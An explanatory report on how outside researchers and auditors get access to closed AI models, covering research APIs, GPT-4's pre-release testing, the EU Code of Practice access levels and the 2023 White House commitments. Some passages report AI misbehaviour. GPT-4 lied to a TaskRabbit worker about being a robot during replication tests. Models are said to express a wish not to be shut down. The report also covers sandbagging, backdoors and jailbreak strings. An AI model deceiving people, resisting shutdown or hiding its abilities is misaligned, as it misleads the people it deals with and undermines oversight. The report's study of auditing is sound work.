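Eight of the interviewees complained that the APIs left out information they needed to interpret their results. Bucknall and Trager illustrate the danger with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by the pseudonymous author janus. Janus had observed a behaviour in a model, assumed that its developer had trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and hypothesised about how this training had caused the behaviour. After publication, several credible sources provided evidence that the model had never had that training.

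The post described how the model behaved and hypothesised that this kind of reinforcement learning was the cause. Anyone who could send prompts to the model could check this behaviour, and the correction did not affect those observations. The hypotheses were all wrong, because the developer had not used that method on the model. Collecting more answers would probably not have exposed the mistake, but one accurate sentence from the developer would have prevented it.

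Other researchers noticed the missing information in time, but it still limited their work. Jerry Wei and colleagues declined to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, because they could not tell whether that training was the only difference between the two. Any difference in behaviour might have had another cause. One of the interviewees had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and suspected that it adjusted only a small part of the model. The interviewee's team trained a second model by the suspected method to make the two roughly comparable, but could not find out whether they had guessed right.

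Another interviewee described the same difficulty with a possible safety problem. Researchers had reported that models trained on human feedback expressed more desire not to be shut down. This is much more worrying if the models developed it on their own than if some training examples encouraged it, and only someone who knows the training data can tell which happened. OpenAI had begun to help modestly by publishing a list that matched the models in its papers to their names in the API. One researcher called the list "hugely helpful".

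### The proposed research API

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs, which would give vetted researchers more than customers get. Besides extensive sampling, such a service would offer:

- information about the model, including which one is answering, its size, how the developer fine-tuned it, and what data it learned from;
- the logits, and a choice of methods for picking the next token;
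- stable versions that remain available after newer models come out;
- fine-tuning, at least of the supervised kind, with an account of the algorithm behind it;
- model families, meaning sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning.

Model families would let researchers run controlled experiments. If two models differ only in that one was trained with human feedback, the feedback is the likely cause of any difference in their behaviour. Jerry Wei and colleagues had to abandon a comparison of this kind.

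The list leaves out inspecting and modifying the model's internals because Bucknall and Trager judged these too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. Their interviews supported this. Most interpretability research at the time used tiny models, and one researcher said that nobody would know what to do with the activations of the largest ones. As a result, though, the proposed service would do little for the researchers who need the deepest access. Interviewees disagreed about whether any API could serve these researchers. One thought outsiders could map some of a model's internal structure without seeing the actual numbers, while another expected even that to reveal much of the architecture, including the number of layers.

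The proposal would address some of the GPT-4 critics' complaints better than others. Stable versions would let researchers repeat published results. Facts about the training data would help explain a model's behaviour. Schmidt and Bender had asked for such facts, but not in confidence. Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to share sensitive details only with the most trusted researchers, who would have to keep them secret, and acknowledged that this might restrict what those researchers could publish. For example, a researcher who traced a stereotype to its source in the training data might be unable to publish the evidence.

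A separate research service also makes it harder to know which model is answering. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) warn that a company might offer researchers a slightly different model from the public one. They therefore advise anyone testing a product's safety to use the ordinary API or public interface, and to keep the research service for questions that need deeper access. However, the ordinary API gives testers the least information.

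### Keeping the model from leaking

Giving researchers deeper access exposes more of the model. Researchers had shown by 2024 that logits can reveal a model's top layer, and Bucknall and Trager warn that full access to activations would let someone approximately reconstruct the weights. Every extra function also gives intruders another place to look for a weakness. A developer can also have reason to withhold facts that would not help anyone rebuild the model, such as its size, which may become a target for competitors.

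Bucknall and Trager mainly proposed giving more access to researchers who were more trusted. Many researchers would get limited access, and a few would get deeper access after signing confidentiality agreements and showing that their security was good enough. Nobody would get more access than their project required. The proposal would require awkward decisions about which group each researcher belongs in and what counts as research.

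Remote analysis, which Shevlane had suggested, would let the developer keep the model hidden from everyone. OpenMined, a group that builds software for studying private data, had worked out a procedure for this by mid-2023. The developer gives the researcher a mock model and mock data. The researcher writes the analysis code, tests it on these, and submits it. The developer runs it on the real system, and the researcher downloads the results. Someone still has to check that the results contain no secrets, and the researcher has to trust that the developer ran the code on the real model.

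These precautions cost money. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal for a public laboratory in the United States, the National Deep Inference Facility, which would provide the computers and software for such studies. This would spare researchers the expense, but they would still need a company's permission to study its closed model there.

### The case for open release, and the case against it

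Under structured access, the developer decides who may study its model, what they may do, and when they must stop. Shevlane foresaw the objection that this concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. Those who favour open release would avoid this by publishing the model, since nobody then needs permission to examine it. The same holds for published data. Harrington and Vermeulen point to LAION-5B, an open collection of images that developers had used to train image generators. Outside researchers audited it and found racist material and images of child sexual abuse. Harrington and Vermeulen thought closed developers were unlikely to allow a similar audit of their own data, partly because of what it might find.

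The case against publishing the weights is that they could be misused. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argue that once a dangerous model is public, people can copy it anywhere and nobody can take it back, so one bad decision puts every country at risk indefinitely. Publication also makes use harder to observe, because a company can see what people do through its API, but neither it nor a government can see what they do with a copy on their own computers. In that respect, they note, openness about a model may reduce what the public knows about its effects.

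They also warn that overly tight restrictions could concentrate power and hold back safety research while models are still safe enough to study freely. They admit that evidence is scarce on both sides and that much of the debate concerns theoretical risks and benefits. One of them, Bucknall, had helped write the 2023 proposal, so the admission comes partly from a supporter of structured access.

Shevlane questioned whether open release spreads power at all. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it. The same technology also benefits some people more than others. Handcuffs are easy to buy, he observed, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Employees cannot use a system for monitoring workers to monitor their boss. Structured access gives power to developers, and he wanted to share that power by having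 other people make some of the decisions. Governments could set standards for access, or require companies to let outside researchers study their models.

This reply works only if someone else makes the decisions, which structured access does not itself ensure. Bucknall and Trager suggested that each company set up a board, independent of its own research, to weigh applications. In 2022, a group led by Percy Liang at Stanford had proposed a review board from outside the companies, but developers could have rejected its recommendations. Harrington and Vermeulen thought legislation might be necessary. Their example was the European Union's Digital Services Act, which allows approved researchers to request data from very large online platforms. A platform may refuse only if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of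 confidential information.

The misuse argument also justifies only some of what developers have withheld. It is a reason to keep a dangerous model's weights private, but a much weaker reason to hide where the training text came from, and no reason for developers to choose which scientists may examine the model.

### The programmes developers set up

In 2023, the main help researchers could hope to get from a developer was a discount like OpenAI's. Cohere, a Canadian developer, announced research grants in July. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere went further for a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker convention that year. They supplied special APIs with high usage limits and didn't ban users for prompts that would normally have led to a ban. About 2,244 people took part. The companies could evidently build a separate interface for testers when they wanted to, but they built this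 one for a single event.

Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six developers between March and August 2024. The review contradicts itself about one of them, Inflection. For the other five it gives the following picture:

| Developer | Help for outside researchers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Credits for the API | A decision in four to six weeks, and no reply to unsuccessful applicants |
| Anthropic | $1,000 in credits for its standard models | Work on safety and alignment, no fine-tuning, and no exemption from the usage rules |
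| Cohere | Grants and access to its models | Work intended for peer-reviewed publication |
| Google | None | – |
| Midjourney | None | Its rules forbid automated use |

At GPT-4's launch prices, $1,000 would have bought about 22,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each, enough for many evaluations. It would not have bought any of the forms of access that Bucknall and Trager's interviewees lacked. The programmes made the customer's API cheaper, but researchers still often had no access to model families, to the base model before fine-tuning and other safeguards, or to the filters around the finished product. Researchers also remained subject to rules written for customers, and several companies had used those rules to suspend people who were testing their models in the public interest.

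Some improvements came through commercial products. By 2024 many developers let API customers fine-tune models, and Google offered fixed versions of Gemini and published the date it would withdraw each one. All the leading companies kept their training data closed.

American researchers could also apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot that distributed computing power and credits donated by industry. A public body chose the recipients, as Shevlane had hoped, but the companies still decided what their donations could be used for. OpenAI contributed up to $1.25 million in credits, with $1 million of it reserved for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits, along with access to models that included GPT-4. Anthropic limited its donation to ten researchers working on climate change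 and excluded evaluations of its own model, Claude.

Applicants to the companies' own schemes had little idea how the companies chose among them. Harrington and Vermeulen cite a study led by Shayne Longpre that found backlogs at some developers, partly because they put few resources into selection. The study also reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get in.

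## How much access does an outside tester need to support a safety claim?

The companies' research programmes mostly offered cheaper use of models that were already on sale. People who test a safety claim before release need access to the unreleased model, and they may need to do more than send it prompts. OpenAI had let recruited experts and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test early versions of GPT-4 before any of the promises of summer 2023.

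### What the testers of GPT-4 found

The experts looked for harm in their own fields. The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search tools. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and many of its answers were wrong or too vague to use. Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code fit into its input, but was poor at writing attacks to exploit them. Another tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a chemical catalogue. With these tools it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

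ARC's evaluation team, then called ARC Evals and now METR, asked the narrower question of whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and spread without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) later called this "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, meaning a system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges.

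GPT-4 by itself only writes text. ARC therefore put it inside a simple program that ran the code it wrote and let it reason in steps and pass jobs to copies of itself. The testers asked whether such a program, on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for a language-model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. Their tasks included:

- a phishing attack, which uses deceptive messages, on a particular person;
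- setting up an open-source language model on a new server;
- making sensible plans, including spotting the weak points in its own situation;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- hiring people for simple jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

In one well-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI presented the exchange as an illustration and gave no success rate for tasks of this kind.

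ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the whole task. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources on its own.

### What those tests allow one to conclude

ARC had several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not fine-tune them and never had the version that OpenAI released. Its result supports the claim that those early versions, inside that program and without extra training for the task, did not manage to replicate. It does not support the same claim about the released model. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and better problem-solving, and that shortcomings in these areas had held the earlier versions back. The result also doesn't show what GPT-4 could have done if it had been fine-tuned for the task.

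ARC's positive findings depend less on how much access it had. The CAPTCHA exchange shows that one version of GPT-4 could deceive a person to complete a task, regardless of what else ARC was unable to try.

OpenAI itself wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" about the released model. It released GPT-4 anyway. ARC Evals later reported a fuller set of tests on GPT-4 and Anthropic's model, Claude. It thought casual users were highly unlikely to bring the tested versions close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. It also found that a developer's fine-tuning could considerably increase the relevant abilities, even when done for other reasons. Ordinary product development can therefore make a test of an early version out of date.

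### How much a clean result proves

Even with the right version, a tester who finds nothing has to ask how much the absence of failures means. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of some kind of prompt. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them in a row produce no harmful answer is

(1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 300, this comes to 4.9%. A tester who sees no failure in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of trials. The table applies this rule to prompts and answers of 500 tokens each, using OpenAI's launch prices and default limits for GPT-4.

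| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $13.50 | 7.5 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $135 | 75 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,350 | 12.5 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | $135,000 | 52 days |

A bound of 1 in 100 still allows nearly 10,000 harmful answers to a million such prompts. For a product with many millions of users, a tester would want a tighter bound from one of the lower rows, and would also need a way to judge the larger number of answers it requires.

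More seriously, the bound covers only the kind of prompt the tester tried. If she repeats ten prompts thirty times each, she gets 300 answers but learns about only ten prompts. Even 300 different prompts drawn from ordinary conversations would show only how the model behaves in ordinary conversations. People who want to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately and keep using one that works. In Chen and colleagues' test of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a well-known jailbreak made the model answer forbidden questions about six times as often. The bound also applies only to the version tested.

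The formula helps even less with a claim that a model lacks some ability. If an agent fails 300 times inside one program, the tester can predict that it will probably fail there again. But the tester can't learn how the agent would do with better tools by repeating the same test, because an agent with better tools is a different system.

### The argument for looking inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and the results depend on those guesses. They may miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. They also cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the model or a filter blocked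 a harmful answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, testers can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. A program can use these to improve an attack step by step, which is much more efficient than the searches available to a black-box tester. The method is harder to apply to text than to images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have used it to find strings of apparent gibberish that get past a model's safeguards and that people would hardly ever find by hand. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open model whose internals they could see, and then used them on the closed models. This supports the view that seeing the internals makes attacks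 stronger, but it also means that testers can get part of the benefit without the closed model's internals. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective of all.

Fine-tuning a model can help testers find dangerous knowledge that even the best prompts may not reveal. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers had shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could undo this training almost entirely. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. This matters if thieves might obtain the weights, or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, as OpenAI already did with GPT-3.5.

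Testers can also look for evidence in the activations. Suppose a developer claims that its model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model did not do so. A tester with white-box access can train a probe on the activations to predict whether the user said he was conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model probably does not represent the difference and so cannot tailor its answers to it. This is better evidence than a collection of examples, though a poor probe may miss information that is there. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect and describe thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem.

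Testers with full access to a model still can't see how the developer made it. Casper and colleagues therefore ask for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Testers who know what the developer has already tried can test other things. If they learn that the people who rated the model's answers came from a narrow group, they know which biases to look for. With the developer's own fine-tuning code, they can avoid weeks or months of working out settings. If they have versions of the model from before and after a safety fix, they can measure what the fix achieved.

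### What black-box testing does well, and the worry about leaks

Some of the evaluators whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 had managed well enough with prompts alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives further reasons to test a model this way. The results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas a finding about internals still needs an argument that connects it to behaviour. Testers can use the same test on rival models of different design because it does not depend on how a model works inside. It also exposes fewer of the developer's secrets.

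The same paper treats black-box access only as the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when a tester needs more. Its position is therefore closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the title of their paper suggests. Black-box tests suit a claim about what customers will usually get from a product. To support a claim that nobody could get a dangerous ability out of a model, even by altering it, a tester needs at least to fine-tune the model.

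Developers' main objection to deeper access is again the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal precautions. Testers could analyze the model remotely, as Shevlane had suggested. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if testers can run almost anything they like. For more sensitive work, testers could come to the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could bind them to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. The paper's authors also say that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, because developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

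Developers and testers would need a procedure for resolving disputes over particular requests, since it is not always clear which data would expose the model. It is also uncertain whether companies could hold outsiders to secrecy as firmly as their own staff without a law to back them up. Fear of leaks is probably not the only reason companies limit access, since deeper tests could also reveal weak performance or careless risk management, causing embarrassment or legal liability. As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had been black-box.

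### What the European Union now calls appropriate access

The EU's 2024 AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet these duties. The European Commission notes that the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting access to a model or ordering its recall.

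Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. An encyclopaedia article of the same name lists two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a good deal while few organisations do this work.

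The Code entitles these evaluators to "appropriate" access, information and time. It is most specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found it much vaguer about access and information. A company can meet the requirement through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not specify which forms of access fall into each category.

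In practice, outside testing fell short of even the definite part of what was proposed. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, were the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research (which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own), and they had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues found more generally that evaluators received inconsistent access and limited information that they often could not verify.

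### Three levels of access, and what each can support

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, one for each of the Code's standards. This is their own reading of the Code, based on what companies and evaluators have made public.

| | Level 1, "best practice" | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers before release; the model's written reasoning; versions from earlier in training; a version without training to refuse; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the tester's own loss function; the filters themselves |
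| Information | Outline of topics in the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; brief statements about internal tests; description and measured performance of safeguards | Methods of the internal tests; settings for tools and sampling | Detailed contents of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; thresholds of the filters |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

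The terms for such access still vary. Casper and colleagues earlier counted fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues, a group that includes Casper, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, meaning limited access to the internals. A published report therefore needs to state what its testers could do, because readers may not be able to tell from the label alone whether the testers could fine-tune the model.

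**Level 1** access lets a tester establish that a model does something dangerous and, when it doesn't, often find out why. If the ordinary version fails at a task and the version without refusal training succeeds, safety training had hidden the ability. The tester can also estimate how much the filters stop by running the same attack with them on and off. If every version fails, the tester can conclude only that these prompts and tools did not bring out the ability. Charnock and colleagues expect such tests to find mostly obvious weaknesses, and think they are suitable for minor updates or models that pose little risk. ARC's access to GPT-4 itself was close to this level.

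At **Level 2**, the tester can try to bring out a dangerous ability by fine-tuning the model. If the model still cannot help with a dangerous task after fine-tuning on good examples, the claim that users will not get such help from it is much stronger. Token probabilities also make rare failures easier to measure. The tester still cannot rule out that a better-funded effort would succeed. If fine-tuning does not bring the ability out, she also has little means of detecting sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test. An outline of the training data is not enough to check whether the data included the test questions. Charnock and colleagues consider this level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and point out that developers have already provided several parts of it on separate occasions.

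At **Level 3**, the tester can search the activations for signs of sandbagging or deception, alter the model's internal states to bring out hidden behaviour, and test the filters separately. With full internal reports and transcripts, the tester can also check the developer's account of its own tests. A low score for a dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks it or that the staff did not try very hard to bring it out, and a transcript can show which. This access would give the best evidence available, but it would not prove that a danger is absent, because the methods for reading a model's internals are immature. The evidence that these methods help comes from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

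More information can change what a tester can report even when access to the model stays the same. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues place such assurances at Level 1, where the tester has to take the developer's word. METR has since gone further with Anthropic, publishing outside reviews in October 2025 and March 2026 of two of the company's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that prompts to a finished model would hardly have revealed.

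The time testers get also affects what they can conclude. In one to three weeks, they can usually run tests they already have, but cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer period brings back one of ARC's problems, because the developer may keep changing the model and the released version may differ too much from the one tested. Developers could reduce this problem by giving testers an early version for the longer work and the final version for a shorter round of repeat tests. Without that second round, the testers' negative findings apply only to the early version.

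### How to give deep access without losing the model

Fear of leaks still limits the higher levels of access. In late 2025, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, brought together evaluators, developers and cybersecurity specialists to work on the problem. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert published the outcome in May 2026, with support from Google, as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They describe a standoff in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, while evaluators lack the information they need to do useful work.

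The framework starts from seven things that can go wrong:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- compromise of an evaluator's login details;
- access that persists after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues pair these risks with six types of access, ranging from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, and give each pairing an indicative severity. They propose technical, procedural and contractual precautions for each risk, and assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. The precautions follow principles familiar from other security work, such as giving people only the access their task requires and ending it at a fixed time.

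This approach makes a general refusal harder to defend, but it does not oblige a developer to give any access. To justify refusing a request for token probabilities, for example, a developer would have to name the risk it fears and explain why no precaution is enough. The severity ratings rest on the judgement of the 39 experts consulted, some of them from frontier developers, and Hurel and colleagues caution that there may be risks that have not been identified publicly.

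## What did the July 2023 White House commitments require, and were they kept?

On 21 July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Biden administration announced that seven American companies had promised to have outside experts test their future models. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a start-up with a chatbot called Pi), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight voluntary commitments. Three bear directly on outside scrutiny: red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and public reports. The other five cover sharing information, guarding unreleased weights, labelling AI-generated sound and images, researching social risks, and using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

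### What the companies promised about testing and reporting

Under the first commitment, the companies would red-team their models both internally and externally. They would develop a detailed programme for this, "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. The programme had to give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways in which a model could make it easier to develop, obtain or use a weapon;
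- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, which may also be useful to defenders;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including its capacity to control physical equipment;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination.

The Alignment Research Center and experts recruited by OpenAI had done much of this work on GPT-4 before the July 2023 commitments, so OpenAI was largely agreeing to continue what it already did.

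In the fourth commitment, the companies recognised that weaknesses may remain even after thorough red-teaming. They agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws such as unsafe behaviour, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. Such programmes can reach testers whom the companies would never have thought of hiring, but the companies did not promise to open them to everyone.

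Under the sixth commitment, the companies agreed to publish a report with every significant new public release within scope. The report should describe the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (in practice, red-teaming) used to judge whether the model was fit for release. Companies could leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Under the first commitment, they also agreed to disclose their red-teaming procedures in these reports.

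The commitment on information sharing was weaker. The companies said they would "work toward" telling one another and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. The commitment's only firm requirement was that they set up or join a forum for developing common standards.

### Questions the White House left to the companies

The document's introduction is stronger than the numbered commitments that follow it. There, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, which means submitting them to external testing and publishing the results. The commitment on red-teaming does not explicitly require companies to finish it before release. That requirement is only implied in the commitment on reports, where adversarial testing is supposed to establish "fitness for deployment".

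The White House did not specify who would choose the independent experts. A company could pick them, pay them and decide how many it wanted. The document does not define "independent", so a professor who regularly consulted for the developer might have counted.

The commitments also set no minimum level of access for external testers. One company could give its experts an ordinary chat window for a day, while another gave them a version without safeguards for a month, and both could say that they had used external red-teamers. The two exercises would support very different claims about the model. A company could even cite the security commitment as a reason to refuse deeper access, because it had promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people "whose job function requires it". The company would decide whether a hired tester met that description.

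Only the company had a duty to publish. The commitments gave its experts no right to publish their own findings or to see the company's account of them before it appeared, and no way to correct that account if it left out something important.

The White House set no level of danger at which a bad test result required a company to delay a release, and it did not require companies to repair flaws and test again. If the experts had found that a model gave real help to someone making a chemical weapon, the company could have reported this as far as was responsible and released the model the next day without breaking the commitment to red-team, though this would have gone against the spirit of the introduction.

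Nobody had the job of checking compliance, and the companies accepted no deadline or penalty. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report published the day the commitments were announced, noted that they called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

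### The clause that exempted GPT-4

The commitments that refer to specific models apply only to generative systems that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. GPT-4 was therefore exempt, and OpenAI could keep all its promises without disclosing anything more about the model, whose secrecy had started the argument.

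The clause was also hard to apply to later models because it contained no measure of overall power. A model weaker than GPT-4 in most respects but much better at chemistry might have been more dangerous and still have fallen outside the clause.

The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it refers to the date of each release, they cover only a model stronger than every model already released, and a company in second place could release its best model without red-teaming it. The examples fit July 2023 better, but the wording allows either reading. On both readings, the commitments did not require external red-teaming of unreleased models that a company was still training or used only internally.

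In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The July clause would have required little of them, because most were not competing to build the world's most powerful model. The version they accepted, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Cohere, for example, would have to red-team a new model that surpassed its previous best, even if GPT-4 remained far more powerful. It could still release a cheaper model below that level without outside testing.

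The September version also has qualifications that were not in the version the first seven companies signed. The eight newcomers had to pay attention to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming had to be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contractual obligations. Under an added passage, companies' responsibilities vary with their role in developing AI. These changes make sense for a firm such as Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to produce advice on chemical weapons, but they also leave each company to decide which risks are relevant. The document does not specify whether the new scope applied to the first seven companies. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

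### A first step towards laws

The White House called the July commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The loosely worded list would have done limited harm if regulations had replaced it within a year or so.

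Supporters treated the commitments as a beginning. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, said he would work with the administration and members of both parties to build on them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would go further in some respects, for instance by supporting a licensing system for highly capable models.

Some advocates of regulation doubted that the companies would do what they had promised. O'Brien and Miller quote James Steyer, founder of the non-profit Common Sense Media, as saying that history showed many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Some experts and smaller competitors feared that only rich companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could afford to comply with the kind of regulation that might follow.

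### How researchers checked the promises

The journalist Melissa Heikkilä made the first broad check for MIT Technology Review in July 2024. She asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that she found evidence of technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. Her evidence was mostly brief replies from the companies themselves, with comments from outside researchers.

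Wang and colleagues wanted others to be able to repeat their check, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the White House text and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence that it did what the indicator described. The researchers accepted only the company's own disclosures up to 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. They searched the documents by hand and used an AI search service to find more. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

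Two of them scored every pair of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole group settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree half the time. A common way to correct for chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If each scorer gave a point about half the time, as the final scores suggest, p_e is 0.5 and κ is about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. It is unclear, for example, how much a company must do before it has "advanced privacy".

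### What the scores show about outside scrutiny

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The conference paper gives the mean as 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, while the company scores it lists average 52.5%. The longer version that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) released in August 2025 gives 52.3%. These differences amount to less than one indicator per company.

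A company's total is a poor guide to how open it is to outsiders. Half of the companies automatically received all four points for watermarking because they had no flagship model that produced sound or images. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came from this rule. Every company also got a point for a forum on information sharing because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The individual indicators are more useful, and the table shows five of them, drawn from the longer version, for the companies that signed in July 2023. "Yes" means the researchers found sufficient public evidence.

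| Company | External red-teaming | All five risk areas covered | Reward scheme for reported flaws, of either kind | Results of adversarial tests published | Non-public information shared with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
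| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

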